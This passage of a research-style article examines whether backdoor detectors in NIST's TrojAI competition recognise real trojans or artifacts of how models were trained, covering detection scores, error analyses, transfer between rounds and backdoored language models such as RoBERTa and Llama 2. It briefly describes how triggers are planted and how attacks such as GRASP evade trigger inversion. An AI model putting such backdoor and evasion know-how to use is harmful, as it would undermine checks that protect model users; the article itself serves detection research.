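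The organizers compared the entries in the detection track with three published detectors. Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion, had an AUC of 0.737. MNTD, which feeds chosen inputs to a network and classifies its outputs, had 0.634, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to look for a trigger, had 0.629. In a separate track, where entrants built trojans meant to be hard to detect, the organizers also used two simpler detectors, one based on a network's accuracy and one on how specifically it responds to its trigger.

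None of these baselines examines the weights directly, so their low scores did not measure how easily weight statistics could separate the two groups. Mazeika and colleagues found the success of the weight-based entries surprising and took it as a sign that trojans are hard to insert without greatly affecting the parameters. The second stage of training may have caused part of that effect. Before the competition, the organizers could have trained a simple classifier on each layer's statistics, as the winning team did, and found that the groups were separable.

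## Which training settings make detectors right or wrong?

NIST designed TrojAI's rounds as experiments and knew how it had made every model, so it could look for patterns in the detectors' mistakes. The program's final report, by Reese and colleagues, contains two such studies. A NIST team covered most of the detection rounds, and a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) looked for causal links in three of them. Both studies found that detectors' results changed with how the organizers had trained the models, but neither tested whether clean and trojaned models had been trained differently, which must be true for a pipeline leak to exist.

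### Predicting a detector's mistakes

NIST's analysts treated each detector as a black box. For each model the detector had examined, they listed the model's settings and whether the detector had classified it correctly, counting a score of exactly 0.5 as a mistake. They then fitted a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "did training last fewer than four epochs?", to predict whether the detector will be right.

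The analysts measured how much a setting matters by its Shapley value, which is the change in the tree's prediction when that setting becomes known, averaged over every order in which the settings could become known. A value of 0.14 for training length means that knowing the number of epochs typically moves the predicted chance of a correct verdict by about 14 percentage points. The analysts ignored the sign of these changes, so they determined the direction of an effect by comparing the detectors' accuracy on either side of a cut-off.

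They normally included only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85 and results for more than half the models, but relaxed these limits in some of the harder rounds. They left out the public training models, which detectors might have memorized. They skipped Round 5 because teams had solved it immediately and some of its supposedly clean models contained triggers.

Before using decision trees, the analysts used eigenvectors to look for settings that varied together with a detector's errors. That method required them to choose two cut-offs, and the decision trees failed to reproduce its findings. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that sensitivity methods make different assumptions and can lead to conclusions that differ in detail and ease of interpretation. Two methods therefore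 need not give identical answers, but the failed replication is still a reason not to rely on any single ranking of settings.

The trees had F1 scores of 95% or more in most rounds, but the analysts calculated these scores on the same data they had used to build the trees. They also put no limit on a tree's depth, and a deep enough tree can memorize individual models. A high score therefore means that the tree describes the detector's past verdicts well, but it is much weaker evidence that the tree would predict the detector's verdicts on new models. In Round 16 the score was only 53%, and NIST drew no conclusions.

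### Epochs, learning rates and batches

Training length had the biggest effect in Round 10, on object detection. The 70 qualifying detectors were right about 94% of the time on models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% of the time on the rest. They also did better on models trained with batches of four images or fewer (92%) than with larger batches (81%).

The table shows the share of correct verdicts in the rounds where NIST reported it. The cut-off between low and high values differs between rounds, and a dash means NIST gave no figure.

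| Round and task | Fewer epochs | More epochs | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, sentiment | 89% | 81% | – | – | – | – |
| 9, three language tasks | 84% | 97% | 83% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 10, object detection | 94% | 75% | 68% | 85% | 92% | 81% |
| 13, object detection | 82% | 76% | – | – | – | – |
| 15, question answering | – | – | – | – | 81% | 85% |
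| 22, malware | 54% | 58% | 61% | 50% | 53% | 58% |

None of the three settings has a consistent effect. Detectors made more mistakes on models trained for longer in Rounds 6, 10 and 13, but fewer in Rounds 4, 9 and 22. In Round 4, training length shifted accuracy by four to five points. Models trained with low learning rates were harder for detectors in Rounds 9 and 10, while those trained with high rates were harder in Rounds 11 and 22. In Round 7, where models picked out names in text, the 16 qualifying detectors showed no sensitivity to either setting, which NIST defines as a shift of at most two points.

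This is partly expected, because the cut-off for "more epochs" was four in Round 10 and 94 in Round 6, so the two rounds' comparisons cover very different kinds of training. The teams also changed their detectors between rounds.

Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. In Round 10, NIST gives margins of about one point for the two accuracies by training length. These margins treat the 4,620 verdicts on short-trained models as independent, but they came from 70 detectors judging the same 66 models, and detectors often fail on the same models. If all 70 had always agreed, the margins would be about 6 points for the short-trained models and 10 for the others. A gap of nearly 20 points would still exceed that uncertainty. The 11-point gap for batch size might not, since only 32 models had the smaller batches. Only 16 models in that round had low learning rates. The 97% in Round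 9 is based on 75 verdicts, the number 25 detectors would give on three models.

The number of epochs may not itself cause detector errors. With early stopping, it depends on how quickly a model learns, so a difficult dataset could both prolong training and confuse the detectors. NIST similarly says it cannot draw firm conclusions from Round 4 because it did not control training length or the accuracy of the trojaned models.

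### Architecture and source data

Detector accuracy depended little on a model's architecture or the dataset used to build it. In Round 4, architecture changed accuracy by about half a point, and the source of the background images changed it by less than one point. NIST found similarly little sensitivity to architecture in Rounds 6, 8, 9, 10 and 13.

One of Round 13's two central questions, according to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, was how detectors adapt to different kinds of images, such as synthetic scenes and aerial photographs. For the one team that met the usual standard, the type of dataset made almost no difference. The largest effects came from two properties that emerge from training, the model's performance on images with triggers and the number of epochs.

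In some rounds, detectors were much more accurate on some architectures than on others. In Round 15, detectors were right on 94% of models built on MobileBERT but only 74% of those built on TinyRoBERTa. In Round 11, one team's detectors were right on 95% of ResNet-50 models and 67% of MobileNet models.

In Round 12, detectors did worse on networks with the ReLU activation function (84%) than on the others (93%), even though all the models shared a learning rate and training length. This difference doesn't make the activation function a leak, although it was among the easiest properties to recover from weights in Schürholt and colleagues' experiments.

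### How little of the design space the models cover

The settings NIST could control in Round 4 allowed about 900 million combinations. The analysts had about 300 models, which covered about 0.00003% of those combinations. In a sample this small, many settings will be correlated by chance, and a decision tree may attribute one setting's effect to another.

The sensible remedy is to train more models, chosen to fill the gaps. NIST's analysts wrote software to do this for Round 11 using SMOTE, which generates new combinations of settings by interpolating between existing models in an under-represented group. But even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 data-centre GPU, so a thousand extra models would need 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours.

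The conclusions sometimes conflict even for similar tasks. In Round 4, detectors had more trouble with trojaned models that were less accurate on triggered images, but in Round 11, also on image classification, they had more trouble with the more accurate ones. NIST suggests that the change may be due to new detectors, new architectures and a better-balanced dataset, which now controlled simulated fog and rain, for example. NIST's account of Round 4 also contradicts itself. The discussion says that a larger share of poisoned training data made trojans harder to detect, but the list of conclusions says that a smaller share did.

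### Looking for causes

APL's team used Tetrad, a program that searches observational data for likely causal links. It produces a graph that separates probable causes from associations that an unmeasured factor might explain. The team specified that a model's settings could influence a detector's score but not the reverse. They then entered the settings and two sets of scores, one from the best submission in the round and one from a combination of each team's best detector.

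Tetrad passed a basic check by finding that the best submission influenced the combined score, which included that submission. It also found possible links between adversarial training and the best submission's scores in Rounds 4 and 6. Results for Round 10 were inconclusive.

Adversarial training had a small effect on detection in Round 4, and the effect is hard to interpret. The organizers used three levels for the number of adversarial-training iterations, and trojaned models at the middle level seemed easier to detect than those at either end. If adversarial training simply hid trojans, one would expect detection to get steadily harder with more iterations. The number of triggers had a clearer effect, as models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one.

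APL had not expected adversarial training to matter, but thought it plausible. It pointed to WANet, a published attack whose creators added disturbed versions of the trigger to the training data with correct labels. Trigger inversion then recovered larger patterns, which looked less suspicious. Adversarial training might have a similar effect on TrojAI's models. However, NIST's decision trees showed no sensitivity to the method of adversarial training in Round 6, one of the two rounds where Tetrad found a link. This weakens the case for a general effect, though it does not directly contradict Tetrad's result, because the studies used different selections of detectors and models.

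To keep the analysis manageable, APL's researchers included only trojaned models, so their study could not have found a link between a setting and the label "trojaned". They listed adding clean models as a possible next step.

### Sensitivity and leakage

A detector is sensitive to training length if its chance of being right differs between long-trained and short-trained models:

P(right | long) ≠ P(right | short)

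Training length is a shortcut cue if it is distributed differently in the two groups of models:

P(long | trojaned) ≠ P(long | clean)

This holds for both pipeline leaks and by-products of poisoning. This condition doesn't involve the detector, so we can't establish that it is met from the detector's errors.

A detector's accuracy can depend on a training setting that reveals nothing about whether a model is trojaned. Suppose half of the clean models and half of the trojaned models trained for a long time, and that long training weakens the signal the detector relies on. The detector might be 94% accurate on the short-trained models and 75% accurate on the long-trained ones, even though training length alone would predict the label no better than chance.

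The reverse can also happen, and is easier to overlook. In the earlier example of a learning-rate leak, 60 of the 100 trojaned models and 40 of the 100 clean models have a high learning rate. A detector that relies entirely on the leak labels all 100 high-rate models trojaned and all 100 low-rate models clean, and is correct for 60 in each group. Its accuracy is 60% at both rates, so comparing accuracy by learning rate would show no sensitivity. A decision tree could detect the pattern only by combining the learning rate with a field that reveals the label, such as the number of triggers.

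The detectors' results depended on training length but not on architecture. These two findings are therefore equally weak evidence that architecture was balanced between the groups and that training length was not.

### Two rounds that look alike

The models in Round 22 identified which packer, a tool for compressing or disguising software, had produced a piece of malware. No detector met the usual standard, so NIST relaxed its limits and analysed five, which had an average AUC of 0.72. Its counts imply that these detectors labelled most models trojaned whether or not they were, and so were right on about 83% of the trojaned models but only 28% of the clean ones.

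For detectors like these, accuracy on any subset of models depends heavily on how many of the models are trojaned. The detectors were right on 61% of the models with lower learning rates and 50% of those with higher ones. This gap could reflect real sensitivity to the learning rate, with equal shares of trojaned models at both rates. But the same accuracies would arise if the learning rate had no effect on the detectors and 61% of the low-rate models were trojaned, compared with 41% of the high-rate models. In that case, the learning rate would leak information about which models were trojaned. Chance would rarely produce so large an imbalance among 462 models, and there is no sign that NIST's procedure did, but the published accuracies aren't enough to rule it out.

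In Round 10, training length, or something that goes with it, affected how well the detectors worked. NIST's counts imply that detectors were right on about 80% of the trojaned models and 87% of the clean ones. If short-trained and long-trained models had differed only in the share that were trojaned, accuracy on both groups would have been between 80% and 87%, but the actual figures were 94% and 75%.

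The reason is less clear. Longer training may have made the trojans harder to detect. Or traces of long training may have made the detectors more likely to label a model as trojaned, which would mean more false alarms on long-trained clean models but also more detections of long-trained trojaned ones. Separate accuracies for clean and trojaned models would help decide between these explanations, but NIST's figures for training length combine the two groups.

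### Whether the settings were balanced

NIST's analysis gives the number of verdicts on each side of a cut-off, but doesn't divide them into clean and trojaned models. NIST's catalogue entries for the Round 10 training and test sets each list 144 models, half of them poisoned, and link to the files, but don't break down the settings by label.

A researcher could make the comparison from the metadata files that NIST includes with each dataset, without running any detectors. The detectors' response to training length in Round 10 is documented, but a leak through training length in that round is only a possibility.

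## Do detection scores hold up when models are made differently?

NIST's studies of detector errors covered one round at a time, so they couldn't establish whether a detector had learned to recognize trojans or NIST's way of making models. A more direct test is to run the detector on models made by a different procedure. A detector that relies on artifacts of one organizer's procedure should fail on these models. But it could also fail because the new trojans are harder to find or leave different traces, and it could succeed because the new models contain the same artifacts. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing how the two procedures differ and what they share.

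### Moving detectors between rounds

NIST took the detectors that teams had built for Rounds 2, 3 and 4 and ran them on the models from all three rounds. It couldn't mix rounds freely, because most detectors work for only one kind of task, but these three all used image classifiers. Reese and colleagues present the results as heat maps of cross-entropy and describe them in words, which this table condenses:

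| Team | Built for | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers | Round 2 | good | slight | poor |
| SRI | Round 2 | good | slight | slight |
| ARM–UCSD | Round 3 | poor | good | poor |
| SRI | Round 3 | weak | fairly good | weak |
| Purdue–Rutgers | Round 3 | good for several entries | good | poor |
| SRI | Round 4 | poor | poor | good |
| Purdue–Rutgers | Round 4 | good for some entries | fair | good |

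Rounds 2 and 3 are the most informative pair to compare because NIST added adversarial training in Round 3 and otherwise kept the design the same. Even so, the ARM–UCSD entries for Round 3 did poorly on Round 2 models, so what they had learned depended on how NIST trained the networks. This is consistent with a shortcut, but adversarial training may also change the trace that a real trojan leaves. Round 4 is harder to interpret because the triggers changed too. Reese and colleagues' example models from Round 4 have triggers that act on particular classes, whereas some Round 2 triggers acted on every class.

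Later Purdue–Rutgers entries worked on more rounds than earlier ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the program. However, when any team's entry did well outside its own round, it was on an earlier round, whose labelled training models the team already had and could have used to tune its detector. No team's entries did well on later rounds, where such tuning was impossible.

Measuring performance by cross-entropy may also exaggerate the failures. Suppose a detector gives every trojaned model in its own round a probability of 0.9 and every clean one 0.1, for a cross-entropy of 0.105. In the next round, all the weights are somewhat different, and the odds it gives each model are 20 times as high. The trojaned models now get 0.994 and the clean ones 0.69. The cross-entropy rises to 0.59, close to the 0.693 of a detector that always outputs 0.5. But the detector still ranks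 every trojaned model above every clean one, so its AUC is 1.0. The heat maps show only cross-entropy, so some of the poor results may come from a shift like this.

A later transfer between rounds went much better. SRI built a detector for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The detector measures how much small changes in what an agent observes alter its choice of action and its estimate of how well it is doing. A classifier then learns from labelled agents which patterns of sensitivity are associated with a trojan. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 in the July 2023 round and 0.98 in the August round, where the grids were different and SRI did no further tuning. The detector did transfer to a later round, but NIST trained both populations. If NIST treated clean and trojaned agents differently in the same way in both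 rounds, a detector that had learned that difference would still have scored well in August.

### What the holdout set can catch

NIST also tested the Round 4 detectors for overfitting by running them on the training, test and holdout models. After a poor first attempt, the Purdue–Rutgers team submitted three entries that overfit, doing very well on the training models but badly on the hidden test and holdout models. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's target. SRI's last entry changed in the same direction.

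In the examples Reese and colleagues discuss, detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. They conclude that the teams had not used repeated submissions to fit their detectors to the test models.

This check can't reveal a shortcut cue that all three sets share. If NIST drew the test and holdout models at random from one population, any detector f that a team fixes in advance has the same expected loss L on both:

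E_test[L(f)] = E_holdout[L(f)]

The equation holds whether f responds to the trojan, to a pipeline leak, or to both. A gap appears only by chance or because the team chose f for its test-set score.

### Round 13

Huster and colleagues, who built the linear weight classifier, say that the training and test models in Round 13 had different distributions and different triggers. NIST doesn't mention any such difference in its description of the round, which lists 128 training, 192 test and 192 holdout models. The models detect objects in either synthetic traffic scenes or aerial photographs. Depending on the trojan, a trigger makes the model mislabel an object, miss it, shift its bounding box or report an object that isn't there.

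Round 10 also used object detection, so the two rounds make a natural comparison. These are the AUC scores on the test models, with a dash where there is no published score:

| Detector | What it examines | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | individual weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| SRI | histograms of weights and singular values | 0.88 | – |
| ICSI | weight statistics for each layer | – | 0.75 |
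| SRI | histograms of weight gradients | – | 0.51 |
| SRI | which objects the model confuses | – | 0.76 |
| ODSCAN | trigger inversion | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The linear classifier's score is no better than guessing. With 192 test models, half of them trojaned, chance alone moves a guessing detector's AUC about 0.04 above or below 0.5. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of their method, and all scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

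The main version's cross-entropy of 1.14 suggests that the classifier had learned something that held only for the training models. Huster and colleagues limited its confidence by choosing the setting that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out training models. If it had found no pattern that carried over from one training model to another, this procedure should have pushed its answers towards 0.5 and its cross-entropy towards 0.693. Instead, it made confident mistakes on the test models. This argument is weakened because the paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier picked its 1,000 weights afresh in each trial. If it picked them once, using all the training models, chance patterns would have looked reliable too.

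Several other features of the round could have contributed to the failure. NIST designed it partly to study spare capacity, which may make a trojan harder to see in the weights. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told entrants that these models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, the photograph collection used for Round 10. The population was also more varied than Round 10's, with three architectures and several image sources. Reese and colleagues note that Round 10, with two architectures and a single dataset, favoured classifiers that learn from labelled models.

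The number of training models is a less convincing explanation. There were about 40 per architecture, and Huster and colleagues say their method generally needs about 50. But the method also had 40 per architecture in Round 15, where it scored 0.97.

ICSI's detector, which also learned from the labelled training models, scored 0.75, so the change between training and test models did not remove every pattern in the weights that predicts the label. The detector summarizes each layer, while the linear classifier depends on particular weights or, in its sorted versions, on particular positions in the sorted list. Using summaries may have made ICSI's detector less sensitive to the change, but neither team tested this.

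ODSCAN, from the Purdue team, tests the model's behaviour. It picks pairs of classes that an attacker might have linked, such as cats that the attacker wants reported as dogs. It then places a patch near the objects in clean images and adjusts it to make the model report the target class. It starts by trying to change all the boxes the model considers, then concentrates on those that respond most. Finally, it checks how often the best patch works and how confident the model is. Because ODSCAN doesn't learn what trojaned weights look like, a change in weight statistics between training and test models shouldn't affect it much.

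A detector's score can still depend on how the organizers tend to design triggers. ODSCAN searches only for polygons, a shape that NIST used in many rounds. This excludes many patches that fool clean models, but an attacker could use another shape. ODSCAN's score of 0.93 is therefore good evidence that it tolerated the changes in Round 13, but weaker evidence that it would find a trojan made by someone who designs triggers differently.

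The published scores don't show whether the linear classifier failed because NIST changed aspects of how it made the models that the classifier had relied on, or because the trojans in the test set left different traces.

### A new trigger with the same training

Huster and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled test, in which they trained 400 networks from scratch to classify clothing images from the Fashion MNIST dataset. Some networks were clean, some had a trojan triggered by a checkerboard, and others had one triggered by a watermark. The checkerboard makes a small total change to the image, while the watermark changes no single pixel by much.

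They split the networks into two halves. Each half contained half of the clean networks and all the trojaned networks for one trigger. They then trained the classifier on one half and tested it on the other, with and without sorting the weights:

| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
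| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The low scores without sorting are weak evidence about transfer, because the unsorted method also did very poorly on these networks when training and test used the same triggers.

With sorting, the classifier still mostly worked on the new trigger, so it hadn't learned only one trigger's pattern. This doesn't rule out a pipeline leak, because the same researchers trained all the networks and apparently used the same procedure for both triggers. If they had trained the trojaned networks for longer than the clean ones, for example, the difference would have appeared in both halves, and a classifier could have passed the test by detecting training length. The paper doesn't give the learning rates or training lengths,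 so this leak is only a possibility.

Lower accuracy, at least, is an unlikely cue here, because clean and trojaned networks had the same average accuracy on ordinary pictures to two decimal places, 0.90 for the fully connected networks and 0.93 for the convolutional ones.

The score of 0.83 is also hard to explain with a shared leak alone. With sorting, as few as 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95 when the triggers didn't change. If the classifier had used only a difference common to all trojaned networks, it should have done equally well in both directions. The drop suggests that part of what it learned from the fully connected networks was specific to the watermark.

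### The same triggers with different training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) kept the triggers fixed and changed how intensively the model trained on the poisoned data, which depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of poisoned examples.

They put trojans into RoBERTa, a language model, using one dataset for judging sentiment and another for recognizing hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each combination of dataset and trigger, they trained models at a light, an ordinary and a heavy intensity. All the models stayed 91% to 95% accurate on clean text, so a buyer who tested only on clean text would not have noticed the trojans.

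Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS, both from the Purdue team, use trigger inversion. The third, taken from the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, computes five statistics for each layer and feeds them to a random forest. The researchers trained it on 100 models of their own, half of them trojaned, with settings from the ranges that TrojAI normally used. Those ranges were fairly narrow. In Round 9, for example, the highest learning rate was only four times the lowest.

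All three detectors worked reasonably well on the 140 sentiment models from Round 9. The table gives the share of each group that they classified correctly:

| Detector | Clean models | Trojaned models |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Layer statistics | 100% | 69% |

On the new models, light training and heavy training each made trojans harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Each count is weak evidence by itself, since 18 coin tosses produce 12 or more heads about one time in eight. The size of some of the drops is stronger evidence. In the most extreme case, on the hate-speech data, the layer-statistics classifier went from detecting 100% of the trojaned models to detecting none.

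Yan and colleagues looked for the reasons in a case study with a sentence trigger. Trigger inversion searches for text that lowers a loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer. The loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after ordinary training but about 5.0 after light training, so a search that reached the trigger might still have missed it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked, and text close to it gave the search almost no guidance. Reese and colleagues describe a related result with GRASP, an attack that evades trigger inversion by making the model's output change more sharply around the trigger.

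The layer-statistics classifier did worst on heavily trained models, whose extra training had moved their weight statistics far from those of the trojaned models it had learned from. This is direct evidence that a detector based on weight statistics can depend on the training settings of its examples. If the classifier had learned the simplest shortcut, that more training means a trojan, it should have flagged the heavily trained models more readily. It more likely learned that trojaned models fall within a certain range of values, which could reflect the trojan, the usual training settings or both.

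Clean models with the same heavy training would have helped decide between these explanations. If the classifier classified them the same way as the heavily trained trojaned models, it would be responding to the training and not to the trojan. Yan and colleagues measured only the share of trojaned models that each detector caught, so their main results include neither false alarms nor AUC. They also studied only one language model and don't state how many trojaned models each percentage is based on.

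PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned sentiment models from Round 9, but almost none of those that Yan and colleagues trained for their own sentiment task, even at ordinary training intensity. The two sets of models used different text and different standards for how well a trojan had to work. Yan and colleagues stopped training once the trigger worked 70% of the time, and their ordinary sentiment models had average attack success rates of 75% to 90%. NIST set a higher bar in Round 9, requiring an F1 score of at least 0.9. PICCOLO may therefore have done well on NIST's models partly because NIST had discarded the weaker trojans.

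### Language-model rounds

Detection scores for large language models fell from perfect to little better than guessing within six months. The April 2024 round used versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 that NIST had refined with ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA. Two detectors reached an AUC of 1.00, but that score is imprecise because there were only 12 test models. If six models are trojaned and the detector's outputs follow bell curves, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would still score 1.00 about four times in ten.

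One of the two detectors, BAIT from the Purdue team, looks for a fixed response that the attacker has taught the model. It tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a response and lets the model continue. If the model keeps producing the same continuation with high probability across many unrelated prompts, BAIT reports a trojan. BAIT doesn't need labelled clean and trojaned models, so it can't pick up differences in how an organizer trained them.

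BAIT also worked on models from more than one source. Its designers developed it on the first version of the April round. NIST then revised the round, and Reese and colleagues report that BAIT scored 1.00 on the revised version at the first attempt, without tuning. The designers also fine-tuned 110 models of their own, using four kinds of open language model and two datasets, and varied the random seeds, training lengths and poisoning rates. Another three models, all trojaned, came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service with its default settings. BAIT's average AUC in these experiments was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods the team had adapted from other uses.

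This is much better evidence of transfer than a score from one round, because NIST, the Purdue team and OpenAI's service used different training procedures. The main limitation is that the team that designed the detector also made most of the models. The trojans also all had a fixed response, which is what BAIT searches for.

SRI's detector, the other one with a perfect score in April, looks for phrases that the model has memorized. It splits a phrase into a beginning x and an ending y and computes

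score(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The score is high when the model produces the phrase readily and the ending is much more likely after that beginning than in general. A model that completes "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" in any context would stand out. The perfect score may therefore be partly due to this by-product of poisoning, which the organizers later tried to avoid. Reese and colleagues don't make that connection.

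NIST built the October 2024 round from language models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors submitted to this round had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is a worse cross-entropy than answering 0.5 for every model would give. NIST considered these detectors too unreliable to include in its study of training settings, so it did not analyze their errors.

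The small training set can't fully explain the fall in scores, since October had 11 labelled models and April had 12. A change in the trojans is a more plausible explanation. The organizers replaced fixed responses with varied answers, and if the October models included this change, a search for one memorized response would have found little. Scores would then have fallen because the trojans were harder to detect, and the fall would not imply that the April detectors had relied on a pipeline leak.

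## How can a shortcut be told apart from a trojan, and how should a score be read?

Transfer results rarely settle whether a detector relied on a shortcut, because too much changes at once. A better test changes the training settings and leaves the trojan alone, or the reverse. These are the main candidates:

| Test | Result that would point to a shortcut | Published for competition models? |
|---|---|---|
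| Predict the label from training settings alone | AUC well above 0.5 | No known example |
| Score the detector within each architecture or setting | Score falls towards 0.5 | For architecture only |
| Train clean models on correctly labelled triggered data | Score falls | Some clean models in Round 9, with no comparison group |
| Train clean and trojaned twins from the same seed | Detector can't tell the twins apart | No known example |
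| Remove the trojan and score the model again | Score stays high | No known example |
| Use models that another team made | Score falls | For a few detectors |

### Classifiers that never look at the model

The closest precedent for the settings-only test comes from membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate such attacks. Each dataset mixes members, which were in the training data, with non-members. Das and colleagues built "blind" classifiers that saw only the texts or image captions and never queried the model. On a fair dataset, a blind classifier could only guess. On these eight, it did better than the best published attack every time, though sometimes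 by very little:

| Data | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, older and newer pages | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Research papers, older and newer | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Research papers, all earlier months against one | members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
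| Research papers, one month against the next | members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The datasets had this flaw because their creators had no random sample of held-back training data and collected the non-members afterwards. In WikiMIA, the members are pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 on. Checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false alarm rate. A classifier based on which words appear in the text did much better.

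Some of the creators tried hard to match the two groups. For the Gutenberg dataset, they took only books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its site later, when its standard preface linked to ".html" files instead of ".htm" files. For LAION-MI, they translated the non-members' captions into English, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and kept captions that were hard to classify. The groups looked alike on average, but 0.30% of members' captions contained a non-breaking space, which the translation program never produced. Rare differences like this can identify some members with almost no false alarms.

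A blind classifier extracts nothing from the model but can score higher than the published attacks, so the attacks' scores are no evidence that they extracted anything from it. This doesn't prove that the attacks used the same differences as the classifier. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers split the data at random or, where that isn't possible, reporting a strong blind baseline next to every attack.

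### A settings-only baseline for trojan competitions

No comparable study of a backdoor benchmark seems to exist as of December 2026. One would take little work for TrojAI, because NIST published each model's settings. A researcher would train an ordinary classifier to predict from the settings alone whether a model is trojaned, then test it on held-out models. The researcher would have to exclude fields that only trojaned models have, such as trigger size, because they reveal the label.

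It would be worth running this test twice, first using only what the organizers chose before training, such as architecture, learning rate and batch size. An AUC clearly above 0.5 would show an imbalance in the design or in the selection of models for release. The second run would add training outcomes, such as the number of epochs under early stopping, final loss and accuracy on ordinary inputs. If only the second run gave an AUC clearly above 0.5, the cue would more likely be a by-product of poisoning.

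A baseline of 0.60 next to a detector's 0.99 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the metadata may omit something that matters, such as a software update halfway through. A baseline of 0.99 would not show that any detector used the settings, but a high score in that round would not be evidence of having solved the intended problem, as with WikiMIA.

APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that looked for causal links in the detectors' mistakes, has already built a tool that could be adapted to test for unbalanced settings. Reese and colleagues describe how its researchers selected the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong, which in most rounds were 4% to 14% of the clean models. For each setting, the researchers measured how far its distribution among these models differed from its distribution in 10,000 random subsets of the same size. The adapted test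 would make the same comparison for trojaned models instead of misjudged clean ones.

APL's finding about false alarms is suggestive at best. Adversarial training was the only one of 20 settings above the 95% threshold in Round 4, but there were only six misjudged models, and on average one setting in 20 would pass the threshold by chance.

In Round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models came from one of the 11 collections of reviews. APL's count of 252 clean models is exactly half the test set, so it apparently included the 47 that contained triggers by accident. The detectors may therefore have been right, and the labels wrong, about some of the models counted as misjudged.

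### Comparing like with like

If the share of trojaned models differs between architectures, scoring a detector separately within each one removes architecture as a cue. Suppose architectures A and B have 100 models each, and 80 of the A models and 20 of the B models are trojaned. A detector scores every A model 1 and every B model 0.

The 100 trojaned and 100 clean models form 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the trojaned model has architecture A and the clean one has B, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, the architectures are reversed and the detector ranks them incorrectly. The other 3,200 pairs share an architecture, so they are ties and count as half. The AUC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. Within either architecture, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

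Huster and colleagues built linear weight classifiers that each cover a single architecture, and reported Round 11 scores of 0.96 for MobileNet, 0.98 for the vision transformer and 1.0 for ResNet. An imbalance between architectures can't explain these scores, but differences in learning rate or training length within an architecture still could.

Splitting the models by every setting at once soon leaves too few in each group. Five settings with two values each would divide a training set of 96 models into 32 groups, with an average of three models per group. It is more practical to group models by the settings-only baseline's prediction, so that the models in each group are about equally likely to be trojaned given their settings. If a detector still ranks models well within these groups, the recorded settings can't account for all of its score.

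Pooling different settings can also hide a real difference. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much the size of the weight changes varied across an adapter's layers. This number perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle then changed the rank, which sets the size of the adapter's matrices. The threshold chosen at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, although the groups remained perfectly separable within each rank. Pooling the ranks would have made the statistic look poor, or much too good if most of the poisoned adapters had high rank.

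### Giving clean models the same treatment

Round 9's decoy phrases and the spurious triggers of other rounds only partly controlled for exposure to odd inputs. A full control would train every clean model by the same procedure as the trojaned models, with the same triggered examples in the same numbers, but with correct labels.

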